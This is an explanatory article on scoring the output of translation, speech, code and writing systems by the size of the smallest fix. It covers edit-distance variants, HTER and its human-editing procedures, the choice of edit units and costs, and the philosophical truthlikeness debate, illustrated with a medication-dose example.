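# Measuring how wrong an output is by the size of the smallest fix

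## What it means to measure an error by its smallest fix

Systems that translate, transcribe speech, write programs or draft reports often produce something nearly right, and people who compare those systems need a number for how wrong each output is. One family of measures counts the edits in the smallest fix, which is the smallest set of changes that would make the output acceptable. This count, called the fix size, is zero for an output that is already acceptable and increases with the amount an editor would have to change.

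Several fields use some version of this measure. In translation, people correct a machine's draft with as few changes as they can, and the score is the number of edits per word. *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) named this score human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER), and *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026) still uses it to measure the effort of correcting current translation systems. Speech engineers report word error rate (WER), the number of word edits needed to turn a transcript into what the speaker said, divided by the number of words said. A compiler, which turns source code into a form a machine can run, can recover from a syntax error by looking for the nearest valid text, and some researchers search for the nearest program that also does what it is meant to do. Grammar checkers and writing assistants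 can be measured by how much an editor still has to change afterwards.

### Counting the edits between two texts

Suppose a doctor's correct instruction reads "Take 5 mg twice daily". One translation system outputs "Take 50 mg twice daily", which is ten times the dose. Another outputs "Take 5 mg two times a day", which means the same thing.

The usual way to count the changes is edit distance, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. The Soviet mathematician Vladimir Levenshtein introduced it in 1965 for error-correcting codes, counting each operation as one edit. Counted in words, the wrong dose is one substitution away from the correct five-word instruction, which gives an error of 20%. The paraphrase needs four edits, which gives 80%. "Two" becomes "twice", "times" becomes "daily", and "a" and "day" are deleted.

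Anyone can do this by eye for a short sentence, but a long one has far too many possible sequences of edits to try them all. Programs instead use dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem first and builds the full answer from them. In the table below, the words of the paraphrase run down the side and the words of the correct instruction run along the top.

| | (nothing) | Take | 5 | mg | twice | daily |
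|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Take | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| mg | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| two | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| times | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| day | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Each cell holds the edit distance between the paraphrase up to that row and the instruction up to that column. The top row and the left column are easy to fill, since getting from nothing to three words takes three insertions, and getting from three words to nothing takes three deletions. Every other cell depends on three neighbours:

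cell = the smallest of (above + 1), (left + 1) and (diagonal + s)

where s is 0 if the word at the side matches the word at the top, and 1 if it does not. The cell above stands for deleting a word, the cell to the left for inserting one, and the diagonal cell for keeping or replacing one. Take the cell where "two" meets "twice". Coming from above or from the left would cost 2. Coming diagonally costs 0 plus one substitution, so the cell gets a 1. The bottom right cell holds the answer, 4.

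Retracing the choices from that corner recovers the edits. Deleting "two" and "times", then replacing "a" with "twice" and "day" with "daily", also takes four edits. Several smallest fixes can tie in this way, but the fix size is still a single number.

### From one reference to every acceptable answer

On these scores, the tenfold overdose looks four times better than a harmless change of wording. The arithmetic is correct, but both comparisons are too narrow because they used only one reference (an output known to be correct) and counted every departure from its wording as an error.

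The remedy is to measure the distance to the acceptable set, which contains all the outputs that would count as correct for the task. Call the output x, the acceptable set A, and the cost of changing x into some other text y c(x, y). Then

fix size of x = the minimum of c(x, y) over all y in A

If A includes the paraphrase "Take 5 mg two times a day", that output needs no edits instead of four. The wrong dose still needs one edit, and its rate stays at 20%, because the closest member of A is still the original five-word instruction. The paraphrase now correctly scores as less wrong than the wrong dose.

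The same problem arises when real sentences are scored against a single reference. In a newspaper sentence that Snover and colleagues use as an example, the machine wrote "the Saudis" where the reference has "Saudi Arabia", and put "this week" at the start instead of after the verb. It also left out "American" before "New York Times". Apart from that omission the two sentences mean the same, yet the machine's sentence needs four edits to match the thirteen-word reference, an error of 31%. They argued that the score should instead use the closest reference among all fluent sentences with the right meaning.

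Dreyer and Marcu (2012), in *HyTER*, tried to write that set down. They thought existing automatic metrics computed distances well and failed only because they had too few references to compare with. Their annotators typed interchangeable renderings for small pieces of a sentence ("prime minister", "PM", "head of government"), then combined the pieces into larger ones, and software stored the result as a network in which every path was a complete translation. They did this for 102 Arabic and 102 Chinese sentences averaging 24 words. When all the annotators' work was pooled, the median Arabic sentence had about 21 billion correct English translations and the median Chinese sentence had about 26 billion. A search algorithm could still find the closest path in under a third of a second if it did not also try reordering words.

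The larger target separated machine translations from human ones more clearly. Machine translations scored about 1.9 times as far from correct as human translations did, compared with about 1.5 times under the best rival automatic metric with three references. But the sets were still incomplete. Human translations made independently of the networks should have scored zero, but on average they were 19% away for Arabic and 34% away for Chinese. Dreyer and Marcu traced about half of those edits to small differences such as an optional "the", a "this" for a "that", or a variant spelling. Building the networks took between four and seven and a half hours of annotators' time per sentence.

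The score is the size of the smallest fix across all acceptable outputs, so leaving some of them out of the set can only raise the score or leave it unchanged. An incomplete set can therefore make outputs look worse than they are, and it penalises unusual but correct wording most. A set that wrongly includes bad outputs has the opposite effect. Speech recognition suffers less from incomplete sets than translation does, because a speaker said one particular sequence of words and the acceptable transcripts differ mainly in spelling and punctuation.

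Computer scientists often define the acceptable set by a rule instead of listing its members. In *The Dyck Language Edit Distance Problem in Near-linear Time*, Saha asks how few insertions, deletions and substitutions turn a string into one that a grammar allows, a problem she traces to work by Aho and Peterson in 1972. The Dyck language consists of properly balanced brackets. The string "(()" is one edit away from it, because deleting an opening bracket or adding a closing one balances the string. An algorithm can find the distance to this set even though the set is infinite. But a rule is only as good as its match with what people mean by correct. If the rule were English grammar, the overdose "Take 50 mg twice daily" would have a fix size of zero, because the sentence is grammatical.

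### Why people want such a score

Marking outputs only as right or wrong gives a near miss the same score as a page of nonsense. Fix size is graded, which matters when improving a system step by step. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained language models to produce an exact film quotation. When they rewarded only the complete quotation, models that almost never produced it by chance failed to learn it, because their failed attempts all earned zero reward. As an alternative, they used edit distance to the quotation, which gives partial credit for getting closer.

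An edit count is also easier to explain than a score on BLEU, a standard translation metric that counts short runs of words shared with the references. Dreyer and Marcu remark that few researchers could tell a casual user what a BLEU score of 27.9 means. In an example from *Edit Distance* (Przybocki, Sanders and Le, 2006), an editor repaired a garbled sentence about a blockade by inserting three words and a comma, replacing one word, deleting another and moving a date to the end. The move counted as a single edit, which made seven edits against a twenty-word reference, or 35%. A reader who doubts that score can dispute any of the seven edits, and a developer who goes through several hundred edits might notice that the system keeps dropping verbs.

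Edit distance also appeals to people because it seems to measure labour. Przybocki and colleagues were preparing evaluations for GALE, a translation programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme chose edit distance because background studies had linked levels of it to translations that military personnel could use directly. Commercial buyers of translation make a similar connection when they set rates. In *Edit Distances and Their Applications to Downstream Tasks*, do Carmo and Kanojia (2024) caution that users often take edit distances for an accurate record of the work editors did and the real errors they corrected, and that this belief affects what translators earn.

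### What fix size gets confused with

People who quote a fix size often mean how much of the output is wrong, how much work the correction takes, or how much harm follows if nobody corrects the error. Each of these can change while the fix size stays the same.

The size of the smallest fix can differ from both the amount of wrong text and the number of errors. If a pharmacy prints a full page of correct instructions under another patient's name, the whole page is wrong for the person who receives it, but the smallest fix is to change the name. The instruction "Take 5 mg" can leave out two necessary words even though every word in it is right. One misunderstanding may take ten edits to fix, as many as ten unrelated slips that need one edit each.

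The work of correcting an output is harder to separate from the size of the fix, because making the edits is part of that work. *How to deal with errors in machine translation* (O'Brien, 2022) follows the translation scholar Hans-Peter Krings in dividing the effort of correcting a translation into the time it takes, the technical effort of typing and moving text, and the cognitive effort of reading, comparing and deciding. Edit distance measures the technical part imperfectly, since an editor who tries two wordings before settling on a third has typed more than the final difference shows. A pharmacist who corrects "50 mg" to "5 mg" deletes one zero, but first has to check the dose against the prescription, and the edit count doesn't include that check.

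In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) measured how long corrections take. Eight professional editors divided up 5,789 English sentences, each in its original form and in the versions produced by two grammar tools, and were told to make minimal edits. An original sentence took 31 seconds on average, and one that a tool had already processed took about 27. The best models for predicting this time from the number and type of edits and the sentence length reached a correlation of about 0.57, which accounts for roughly a third of the variation. Rewriting a phrase and changing punctuation had the largest effects. Deciding whether a sentence needed correcting also took time, which the size of the fix leaves out, since a correct sentence has a fix size of zero but still has to be read.

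The kind of edit matters in longer writing too. *MindCopilot* (2026), a study of people writing with language models, criticizes character-level edit distance for giving the same weight to correcting a factual name as to a trivial change of letters. It proposes a distance that gives more weight to changes of fact, method or strength of claim, and reports that this fits people's editing effort better. This distance is still meant to estimate effort, though, and a vital correction can take very little.

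Severity, the harm an error would do if nobody corrected it, depends on what a reader does with the output. The misspelled instruction "Take 5 mg twise daily" is one word away from correct, so it scores 20%, the same as the overdose, but the patient who reads it still takes the right dose. The medication-safety organisation ISMP Canada warns that a misplaced zero can cause a tenfold error, and CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a case in which a wrong digoxin dose on a patient's transfer list ended in a death and a settlement of more than $1 million. Enlarging the acceptable set does not help to distinguish the misspelling from the overdose, because both really are one edit outside it. Severity may still tend to rise with fix size over a large number of outputs, if systems that make more errors also make worse ones. That tendency would come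 from the systems and their errors, and only evidence on harm, such as clinicians' judgements, could establish it.

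## Choosing what counts as one edit and what it costs

The formula for fix size contains a cost, c(x, y), that somebody has to choose. They must decide what counts as one edit, which kinds of edit to allow, what each kind costs, and what length to divide the total by. These choices can change which of two outputs looks worse, even when everyone agrees on the correct text.

### The unit

For example, the correct text of a medicine leaflet might be two lines, "Take 5 mg twice daily" and "Store below 25 degrees". It has 44 characters (counting spaces and the line break), nine words and three facts (the dose, the frequency and the storage temperature). The table shows three mistakes, each made on its own, with the number of edits needed to correct it and the rate, which is that number divided by the length of the correct text in the same unit.

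| Unit | "50 mg" for "5 mg" | "weekly" for "daily" | "twise" for "twice" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | 1 (2%) | 4 (9%) | 1 (2%) |
| Word | 1 (11%) | 1 (11%) | 1 (11%) |
| Stated fact | 1 (33%) | 1 (33%) | 0 |
| Line | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) |

The rate for the wrong dose runs from 2% to 50% depending on the unit, so a character rate from one evaluation can't be compared with a word rate from another. The unit also changes how the mistakes rank. In characters, "weekly" is four times as bad as a tenfold overdose because it shares few letters with "daily". In words, all three mistakes tie. Only the count of facts separates the misspelling from the two mistakes that would mislead a patient. However, a person or a model has to list the facts and check each one, whereas a simple program can count words. Lines are the coarsest unit, since a line counts as one edit whether it contains one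 mistake or five.

For computer programs, one edit can also mean inserting, deleting or changing a node in the syntax tree that a compiler builds from the source code. Each operation in the tree is a node, with its inputs branching off below it. In most languages, changing the indentation doesn't change the tree, so it counts as zero edits. Renaming a variable that appears in twenty places counts as twenty edits, although the program still does the same thing.

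A tree still describes only how the program is written. In *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2018) describe a repair tool that stopped a charting program from crashing by adding one line, which makes the drawing method quit before it draws anything. This edit is tiny in any of these units. They instead compare the statements that the program executes before and after the change, because a correct repair should leave the tests that already passed running much as they did. On a set of 139 machine-made repairs, this method rejected 56.3% of the incorrect ones and none of the correct ones. It also did better than measures of how much the repair changed the program's text or meaning. These results are evidence that the method helps tell correct repairs from incorrect ones, but not that it measures how wrong the original program was.

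### The operations, and the trouble with moved text

Levenshtein's distance leaves out moving words, one of the four central editing actions in do Carmo and Kanojia's account. A distance based on the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, also leaves out replacement, so correcting the wrong dose takes two edits (delete "50", insert "5") instead of one. The Damerau-Levenshtein distance adds a swap of two neighbouring words, which makes "mg 5" one edit away from "5 mg" instead of two.

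Leaving out moves has the largest effect. Suppose a system prints the leaflet's two lines in the wrong order and also writes "50 mg". Without a move, the smallest fix deletes the four words of the storage line from the top, reinserts them at the bottom and replaces the dose. That is nine edits in a nine-word text, or 100%, the same score as nine unrelated words would get. A person would only cut and paste one line and delete a zero. The gap between the score and the work a person would do grows with the length of the misplaced block, since moving a 300-word section can add 600 word edits. Translation edit rate (TER) counts moving a run of words as one edit, which reduces the leaflet's total to two edits, or 22%.

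Moves make the smallest fix much harder to find. If blocks of text can move, multiply and disappear, finding the exact minimum is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large input. Devatine and Abraham (2024), in *Assessing Human Editing Effort on LLM-Generated Texts via Compression-Based Edit Distance*, get around this with an approximation that borrows from file compression. The Lempel-Ziv 77 method (LZ77) reads a text from left to right and cuts it into phrases, each of which is the longest stretch that has already occurred earlier. To compare a draft S with its corrected version T, they join the two with a divider and count the phrases that the corrected version adds:

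d(S → T) = LZ(S | T) − LZ(S)

For the leaflet with its lines swapped, the corrected text adds four phrases, which are "Take 5", "mg twice daily", the line break and the whole storage line. The divider brings the total to five. A 300-word storage section would add no more to the count than a four-word line. Counting the phrases takes time proportional to the length of the text. Devatine and Abraham cite a proof that the result is an upper bound within a factor of four of the exact distance.

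To test the measure, Devatine and Abraham had an Anthropic model from early 2024 answer 200 accounting questions in French without access to the reference material. Four accounting experts then each corrected all 200 answers using that material, which gave 800 timed edits. The compression distance between draft and correction correlated at 0.71 with editing time, compared with 0.68 for Levenshtein distance, 0.62 for CharacTER (a character-based variant of TER) and 0.42 for TER itself. The experts could also paste sentences from the reference material. When Devatine and Abraham added that material to the draft before measuring, so that pasted text counted as copied, the correlation rose to 0.81 for compression distance but fell to 0.59 for Levenshtein distance and 0.28 for TER.

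Most of the advantage therefore comes from recognising pasted text. On an older set of English–Spanish translations, where five translators worked in a tool without block operations, the two leading distances correlated almost equally well with editing time. The correlations ranged from 0.55 to 0.73, and the two distances differed by at most 0.04 for each translator. Someone whose editors rarely move or paste text would gain little by switching.

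The compression distance is also a poor measure of correctness, because a draft that ends with a dangerous instruction can get the same score as a perfect one. If the correction only removes the draft's last paragraph, the corrected text adds the divider and one long phrase, just as it would if nothing had changed. That score is reasonable as a measure of effort, since deleting a paragraph is quick.

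### The price of each edit

Plain edit distance gives every edit a cost of 1. A database manager might want the costs to differ. *Properties of Inconsistency Measures for Databases* (Livshits, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) suggests that changing a person's zip code could cost less than changing the country, which could cost less than deleting the whole record. The costs also affect which fix is the smallest. If inserting and deleting a word cost 1 each and replacing one costs 3, the smallest fix for the dose is to delete "50" and insert "5", for a total of 2. Raising the replacement cost further would not change this result.

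Measured editing times can be used to decide how much each edit should count. Vadehra and colleagues used their timed grammar corrections to build a scorer called Post-Editing Effort in Time (PEET), which ranks grammar tools by the time a human editor would need to finish correcting their output. Software first compares the tool's output with the corrected sentence and labels every edit by type, such as punctuation, preposition or spelling. A linear regression then predicts the editing time from the number of edits of each type and the sentence lengths.

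In the regression, rewording has a weight of 10.15, punctuation 4.55, prepositions 4.03 and spelling 1.87. These weights are not in seconds per edit, because Vadehra and colleagues rescaled the count of each type of edit by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the count varies between sentences. A type of edit can get a large weight because each one is slow to make or because some sentences need many more of them than others.

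Weighting more types of edit separately also made very little difference. Using 24 types instead of three broad kinds (missing, unnecessary and replaced words) raised the correlation between predicted and actual times only from 0.559 to 0.565, and an even finer division gave 0.563. The average prediction error stayed near 19 seconds, for sentences that took around half a minute.

PEET had mixed results in ranking tools. Vadehra and colleagues compared its order with people's rankings of 33 tools, using a rank correlation that would be −1 if the tools with the least predicted work always ranked highest. On two text collections with the same six tools, the correlation was −0.96 and −0.71. On two other rankings, of 12 and 15 tools, it was 0.48 and 0.18, so people did not prefer the tools predicted to leave less work. A plain word edit rate, which counts edits without weighting them, matched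 or beat PEET in all four comparisons.

Better edit weights might not have helped, because the comparison used corrections that editors had written without seeing the tools' outputs. Such references make a thorough rewrite look worse than it is. In the ranking of 15 tools, people preferred the corrections by GPT-3.5 and by human editors, which made roughly two to three times as many changes as the others.

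### The length to divide by

An edit count tends to grow with the length of the text, so most published scores divide it by some measure of length. Suppose the system leaves out the storage line and wrongly writes "50 mg". The fix takes one replacement and four insertions. Dividing these five edits by the nine words of the correct text gives 56%, but dividing by the five words of the output gives 100%.

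Dividing the number of edits by the length of the correct text can also give a rate above 100%. If the system copies the leaflet's nine words correctly and then adds twenty words of invented advice, the twenty deletions give a rate of 222%. Dividing by the length of the longer text instead gives 69% here and never more than 100%, but a system can then lower its rate by padding the output.

Error rates from several texts can also be combined in two ways, by pooling the words or by averaging the rates. If a one-word heading is wrong and the 99-word paragraph below it is right, pooling gives an error rate of 1% and averaging gives 50%. Pooling suits someone estimating the total amount of correction, while averaging gives a short text as much influence as a long one. Neither helps a pharmacist decide whether to hand out a particular leaflet. A wrong dose in a 900-word leaflet gives a rate of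 about 0.1%, but the pharmacist needs to know that there is one error and where it is.

Raclavský's *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude* describes a score for theories that divides the number of wrong claims by the total number of claims. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the forecast "hot, dry and still" scores 2/3 and "hot and dry" scores 1/2. Taken literally, this rule gives the forecast "hot" a perfect score of zero, although it leaves out the rain and the wind. Counting each omission as an error, and dividing by the number of facts the output should have stated, would remove the reward for saying less.

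### Formal requirements on a repair cost

With so many versions available, it would help to have a general test that a good one must pass. Livshits and colleagues devised such a test for databases that break their own rules. In their example, a table lists five airports, and airports in the same town must have the same country and continent. Four of the records are for Key West, but they disagree about whether the country is "US" or "USA" and whether the continent is "NAm" or "Am". Besides giving zero to a database that breaks no rules, a measure of inconsistency should meet four requirements:

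- Positivity: the score is above zero whenever the database breaks a rule.
- Monotonicity: making the rules stricter never lowers the score.
- Bounded continuity: no single repair has an outsized effect. If a repair lowers the score of one inconsistent database by some amount, every other inconsistent database must offer a repair that lowers its score by at least a fixed fraction of that amount.
- Progression: as long as the database breaks a rule, some single repair lowers the score.

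Several obvious measures fail. One that only labels the data consistent or inconsistent lacks progression, because the label can stay the same until the last repair. Counting the pairs of records that conflict lacks bounded continuity, because deleting one bad record may remove a thousand conflicts, while each later deletion may remove only one.

The minimum cost of repair meets all four requirements. Any repair that satisfies strict rules also satisfies looser ones, so making the rules stricter cannot lower the minimum cost. Each step of a minimum-cost repair lowers the remaining cost, and if every deletion has a cost of one, no deletion can lower the total by more than one. The same reasoning works for the edit distance from a text to its acceptable set, as long as the distance isn't divided by a length.

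The drawback is that finding the minimum is often NP-hard, even for simple rules. For repairs that only delete records, Livshits and colleagues found a substitute that a computer can calculate quickly and still meets all four requirements. It allows deleting a fraction of a record, as long as the fractions for any two conflicting records add up to at least one. Deleting half of each of the five airport records satisfies this with a total of 2.5 deletions, where the true minimum is 3. They found no such substitute for repairs that change values.

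These requirements favour the smallest fix over cruder counts, but they do not determine what counts as one edit. The airport table needs three edits if an edit deletes a record and four if it changes a value, and the minimum number of edits meets the requirements either way. *Repair-Based Degrees of Database Inconsistency* (2018) makes this dependence explicit by defining the degree of inconsistency relative to the repairs the user allows.

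### When a change of terms reverses the count

A debate in the philosophy of science suggests that logic alone can't determine what counts as one edit. Since the 1960s, philosophers have tried to say what makes one false theory closer to the truth than another, a property they call truthlikeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001), Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved in 1974 that Karl Popper's definition fails because it never ranks one false theory above another. Tichý proposed counting mistakes about basic traits instead. If the weather is hot, rainy and windy, the theory that it is cold, rainy and windy contains one mistake, and the theory that it is cold, dry and still contains three.

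Miller replied by describing the same weather in different terms. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is either hot and windy or cold and still. The true weather is then hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan, and the theories translate as follows.

| Theory | Mistakes | The same theory in Miller's terms | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
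| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The best theory has become the worst, although neither the weather nor the theories have changed. We can't reject "Minnesotan" as a compound of simpler ideas, because someone who grew up with Miller's terms could equally define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

Miller (1975), in *The accuracy of predictions*, went on to argue that measurements have the same problem. Fitelson (2011), in *Accuracy, Language Dependence and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, gives an example with two quantities, x and y, whose true values are 0 and 1. One hypothesis predicts 0.15 and 1.225. Another predicts 0.1 and 1, which is closer on x and exactly right on y. The same situation can also be described by the quantities y − 2x and 2y − 3x, whose true values are 1 and 2. The first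 hypothesis implies 0.925 and 2 for these, while the second implies 0.8 and 1.7, which is farther off on both.

Even when the facts are described in ordinary words, the choice of which facts to check can reverse the ranking of two outputs. Suppose the correct instruction is "5 mg twice daily", which amounts to 10 mg a day. One system writes "50 mg twice daily" and another writes "10 mg once daily". An evaluator who checks the dose and the frequency finds one error in the first output and two in the second. An evaluator who checks the dose and the daily total finds two errors in the first, which gives 100 mg a day, and one in the second, whose daily total is right. Both pairs of facts are sensible to check, and each pair determines the other.

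One reply is that "hot", "rainy" and "windy" are more basic terms than "Minnesotan" because they pick out real features of the world and it does not. But it is hard to know in general which terms do this. The philosopher David Armstrong left that question to developed science, which doesn't much help someone who has to estimate closeness to the truth now.

Tichý replied that the two descriptions do not mean the same thing, because a possibility's place among the other possibilities is part of what it is. In the first vocabulary, "cold, rainy and windy" differs from the truth in one respect, while its supposed translation differs in every respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out the uncomfortable result that two groups of researchers could face the same evidence and reach corresponding conclusions, yet one group would be close to the truth and the other far from it.

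Raclavský defends Tichý by comparing the choice of terms to the choice between metres and yards, where people should convert their measurements to one system before comparing them. This is a good reason not to mix vocabularies, but it gives no reason to prefer one over another. Converting metres to yards never changes which of two objects is farther away, but Miller's translation reverses the order. Miller replied in 2008, and Raclavský's *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude Vindicated* dismissed much of that reply as misunderstanding.

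In a more recent reply, Eyre (2024) adjusts the penalties when the terms change. *Corroboration and uncertainty* replaces hot and cold with +1 and −1, does the same for rain and wind, and assumes that errors in the three are equally large and independent. Errors in Miller's terms are then linked, because a mistake about heat changes all three. When the calculation accounts for this, "cold, rainy and windy" gets a penalty of 4 in either vocabulary and "cold, dry and still" gets 12, which preserves Tichý's order. But Eyre notes that assuming equal and independent errors in Miller's terms instead would give Miller's order. Setting the penalties therefore still requires deciding which terms are basic.

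An evaluator can decide which terms are basic more easily than a philosopher can, because the text's purpose can guide the choice. If patients act on the dose and frequency in a leaflet, those are the facts to count, even though others, such as the daily total, follow from them. Counting words avoids the need for a list of facts, but the result still depends on the leaflet designer's decision to state a frequency rather than a daily total. An evaluator should therefore choose the units and their weights before seeing any outputs, apply them to every system and publish them with the score. The evaluator should also repeat the count with another sensible list of facts. If the ranking reverses, the number of corrections cannot settle which system is better, and the evaluator has to argue for one list over the other.

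## Asking people to make the smallest correction to a translation

Once an evaluator has decided what counts as an edit, someone has to find the smallest fix. Writing down every acceptable translation takes hours per sentence. Human-targeted translation edit rate (HTER) is much quicker to obtain because an editor only has to find one acceptable translation close to the machine's.

The score depends on the editor as well as the translation. Changing more than necessary (over-editing) raises the number of edits above what the smallest fix requires, while leaving errors in the text (under-editing) can lower it below that.

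### How TER counts the edits

HTER uses the same count as TER and differs only in the reference. The formula for TER is

TER = number of edits / average number of words in the references

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one word, or moves a run of words any distance. Punctuation marks count as words, and correcting a capital letter counts as an edit. If there are several references, the program counts the edits needed to match the closest one and divides by the average length of all the references.

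Allowing moves makes the exact minimum too slow to find, so Snover and colleagues use a greedy search, which takes the best step available at each point and never goes back. The program first computes the ordinary edit distance, without moves. It then tries moving runs of words in the output to places where the reference has exactly the same words, and keeps the move that lowers the distance most. It repeats this until no move lowers the distance, then adds the number of moves to the remaining distance.

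In one example, the reference is "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American New York Times", and the machine wrote "This week the Saudis denied information published in the New York Times". Without moves, the two are six edits apart, because all five words before "information" need replacing and "American" is missing. Moving "this week" after "denied" counts as one edit and leaves three more. The total is four edits, or 31% of the 13 words in the reference.

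A move that lowers the distance by only one doesn't reduce the total number of edits, because the move itself counts as one. The program makes such moves anyway, because Snover and colleagues found that they match up the words more sensibly and often lead to a lower total later. The search can still miss the combination of moves with the lowest total. It always ends with a real sequence of edits, though, so TER can overstate the distance to a reference but never understate it.

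### Making a targeted reference

TER still charges the machine for writing "the Saudis" instead of "Saudi Arabia". HTER avoids this by measuring the distance to a targeted reference, which an editor makes from the machine's own translation. Snover and colleagues used the following procedure:

1. They coached the editors, mainly by teaching them which changes TER counts as edits. The editors also compared techniques for keeping the count low.
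2. An editor read the machine's translation alongside four ordinary references and the neighbouring sentences. The editors were native English speakers who did not need to know Arabic, because the references gave them the meaning.
3. The editor corrected the translation until it was fluent and meant the same as the references. The screen showed a running count of the edits.
4. Another editor, who could not see the machine's translation, checked the corrected version for meaning and fluency and fixed any remaining errors.
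5. A program counted the edits between the machine's translation and the corrected version, then divided by the average length of the ordinary references.

The coaching was meant to prevent over-editing. Snover and colleagues argued that editors with no reason to keep the number of edits low would do whatever was easiest, such as pasting in one of the references, which would make the scores much too high. They divided the number of edits by the length of the ordinary references so that "crafty annotators" couldn't lower their scores by writing long corrections.

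In one example, an expert comments on some bodies. The machine wrote "the situation of the matter is linked to the dead bodies", and the editor changed this to "the matter is linked to the condition of the dead bodies", moving one phrase and replacing one word. The ordinary reference translations shown with the example mention only "bodies", so a comparison with them would count "dead" as an error. The editor could tell from the context that the word was right and left it in.

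### The test in 2006

Snover and colleagues tried the method on 100 Arabic sentences, each translated into English by two systems. One system was among the best in a 2004 evaluation and the other among the weaker ones. Two editors corrected each translation, taking an average of three to seven minutes per sentence.

The average rate fell from 49.6 edits per 100 words with the four ordinary references to 33.5 with a targeted reference, so about a third of the apparent error came from comparing the translations with the wrong text. Word replacements fell most, from 25.8 to 14.6 per 100 words, probably because editors accepted synonyms. The gap between the two systems grew from 7.2 points to 12.5.

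The final check changed an average of 0.63 words per sentence and raised the HTER, because the original editors had been too lenient. Most of the errors they had missed were small, such as a verb that did not agree with its subject. Coaching people to make few edits may encourage such oversights, since every error they miss also lowers the HTER.

Snover and colleagues tested whether HTER measured quality by comparing it with the ratings of two judges, who had scored each translation for fluency and for how well it kept the meaning. HTER's correlation with the average of the two judges' ratings was 0.630. The correlation was 0.539 for TER with four ordinary references and 0.390 for TER with one. The two judges' ratings correlated with each other at only 0.478.

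Counting edits predicted a judge's ratings better here than another judge's ratings did, but the advantage is smaller than it looks from these figures. Averaging two people's ratings cancels some of their individual quirks, which makes the average easier to predict than either person's ratings. HTER's correlations with the judges taken separately were 0.506 and 0.575, still higher than the correlation of 0.478 between the two judges.

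GALE, the DARPA translation programme, adopted HTER and controlled the editing more closely. *Linguistic Resources in Support of Various Evaluation Metrics*, by Cieri, Strassel and colleagues, describes how the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language data for research, organised the work. The editors were typically professional editors and proofreaders. They took a skills test, trained for half a day, retook the test, and then corrected a small practice set and received detailed feedback on how to lower the score. Four editors worked on each system's output. It went through two independent rounds of correction focused on meaning, and the result of each round went through another pass focused on reducing the number of edits. GALE used the lowest-scoring version of each segment. Experienced editors worked at about seven words a minute, so a single pass over 100,000 words would take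 about 240 hours.

Choosing the lowest score makes sense if every version is correct, because no correct version can need fewer edits than the smallest fix. But it also favours versions where the editors missed an error. Snover and colleagues ended with a check for remaining errors, while GALE's last pass mainly looked for ways to make fewer edits, so under-editing was a greater risk in GALE.

### A larger test without coaching

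HTER became by far the most widely used measure based on targeted references, although the evidence for it came from two systems and one pair of languages. Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2016) tested HTER again in *Is all that Glitters in Machine Translation Quality Estimation really Gold?*, using translations from 131 systems in nine language pairs. The translations came from the 2013 evaluation at WMT, an annual machine translation conference where research teams test their systems on the same texts.

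Graham and colleagues collected between 15 and 80 ratings of each translation, so that the result would not depend on one or two judges. Online workers rated on a 100-point scale how well the translation expressed the meaning of a reference. The researchers discarded the ratings of workers who could not reliably tell a translation from a deliberately damaged copy. Volunteer editors then corrected every translation in their native language. Their instructions were to make the text grammatical and give it the same meaning as the reference, with as few changes as possible. Nobody coached them or told them what the corrections were for.

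The table gives the correlation between each measure and the workers' ratings. The measures in the last three columns all use the volunteers' corrections as the reference and differ only in how they compare a translation with its correction.

| Languages | TER, ordinary reference | HTER | WER, targeted reference | BLEU, targeted reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to English | 0.230 | 0.607 | 0.560 | 0.612 |
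| German to English | 0.480 | 0.779 | 0.796 | 0.845 |
| Spanish to English | 0.389 | 0.669 | 0.660 | 0.664 |
| French to English | 0.508 | 0.674 | 0.668 | 0.740 |
| Russian to English | 0.041 | 0.589 | 0.593 | 0.588 |
| English to German | 0.247 | 0.543 | 0.556 | 0.582 |
| English to Spanish | 0.315 | 0.732 | 0.733 | 0.710 |
| English to French | 0.271 | 0.654 | 0.609 | 0.637 |
| English to Russian | 0.421 | 0.550 | 0.557 | 0.573 |

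A targeted reference helped in every language pair. In Russian to English, it raised the correlation from almost zero to 0.589. The choice of metric mattered much less. WER doesn't allow moves, but its correlation was within 0.05 of HTER's in every pair. BLEU did significantly better than HTER for German to English and French to English, and the other seven differences between them were not statistically significant.

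In 2006, HTER beat BLEU by 0.630 to 0.579 when both used targeted references. Graham and colleagues argue that coaching the editors gave HTER an unfair advantage, because they had learned which edits TER counts. An editor who knows that TER counts moving a ten-word phrase as one edit, the same as changing one word, can use moves freely. The best corrections for TER may not be the best for BLEU. Snover and colleagues had mentioned this possible bias but still concluded that HTER was better. With uncoached editors, HTER's lead disappeared.

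Graham and colleagues also suspected that using one strong and one weak system had exaggerated the 2006 correlation. This objection is weaker because Snover and colleagues had found no significant difference when they used only one system's translations.

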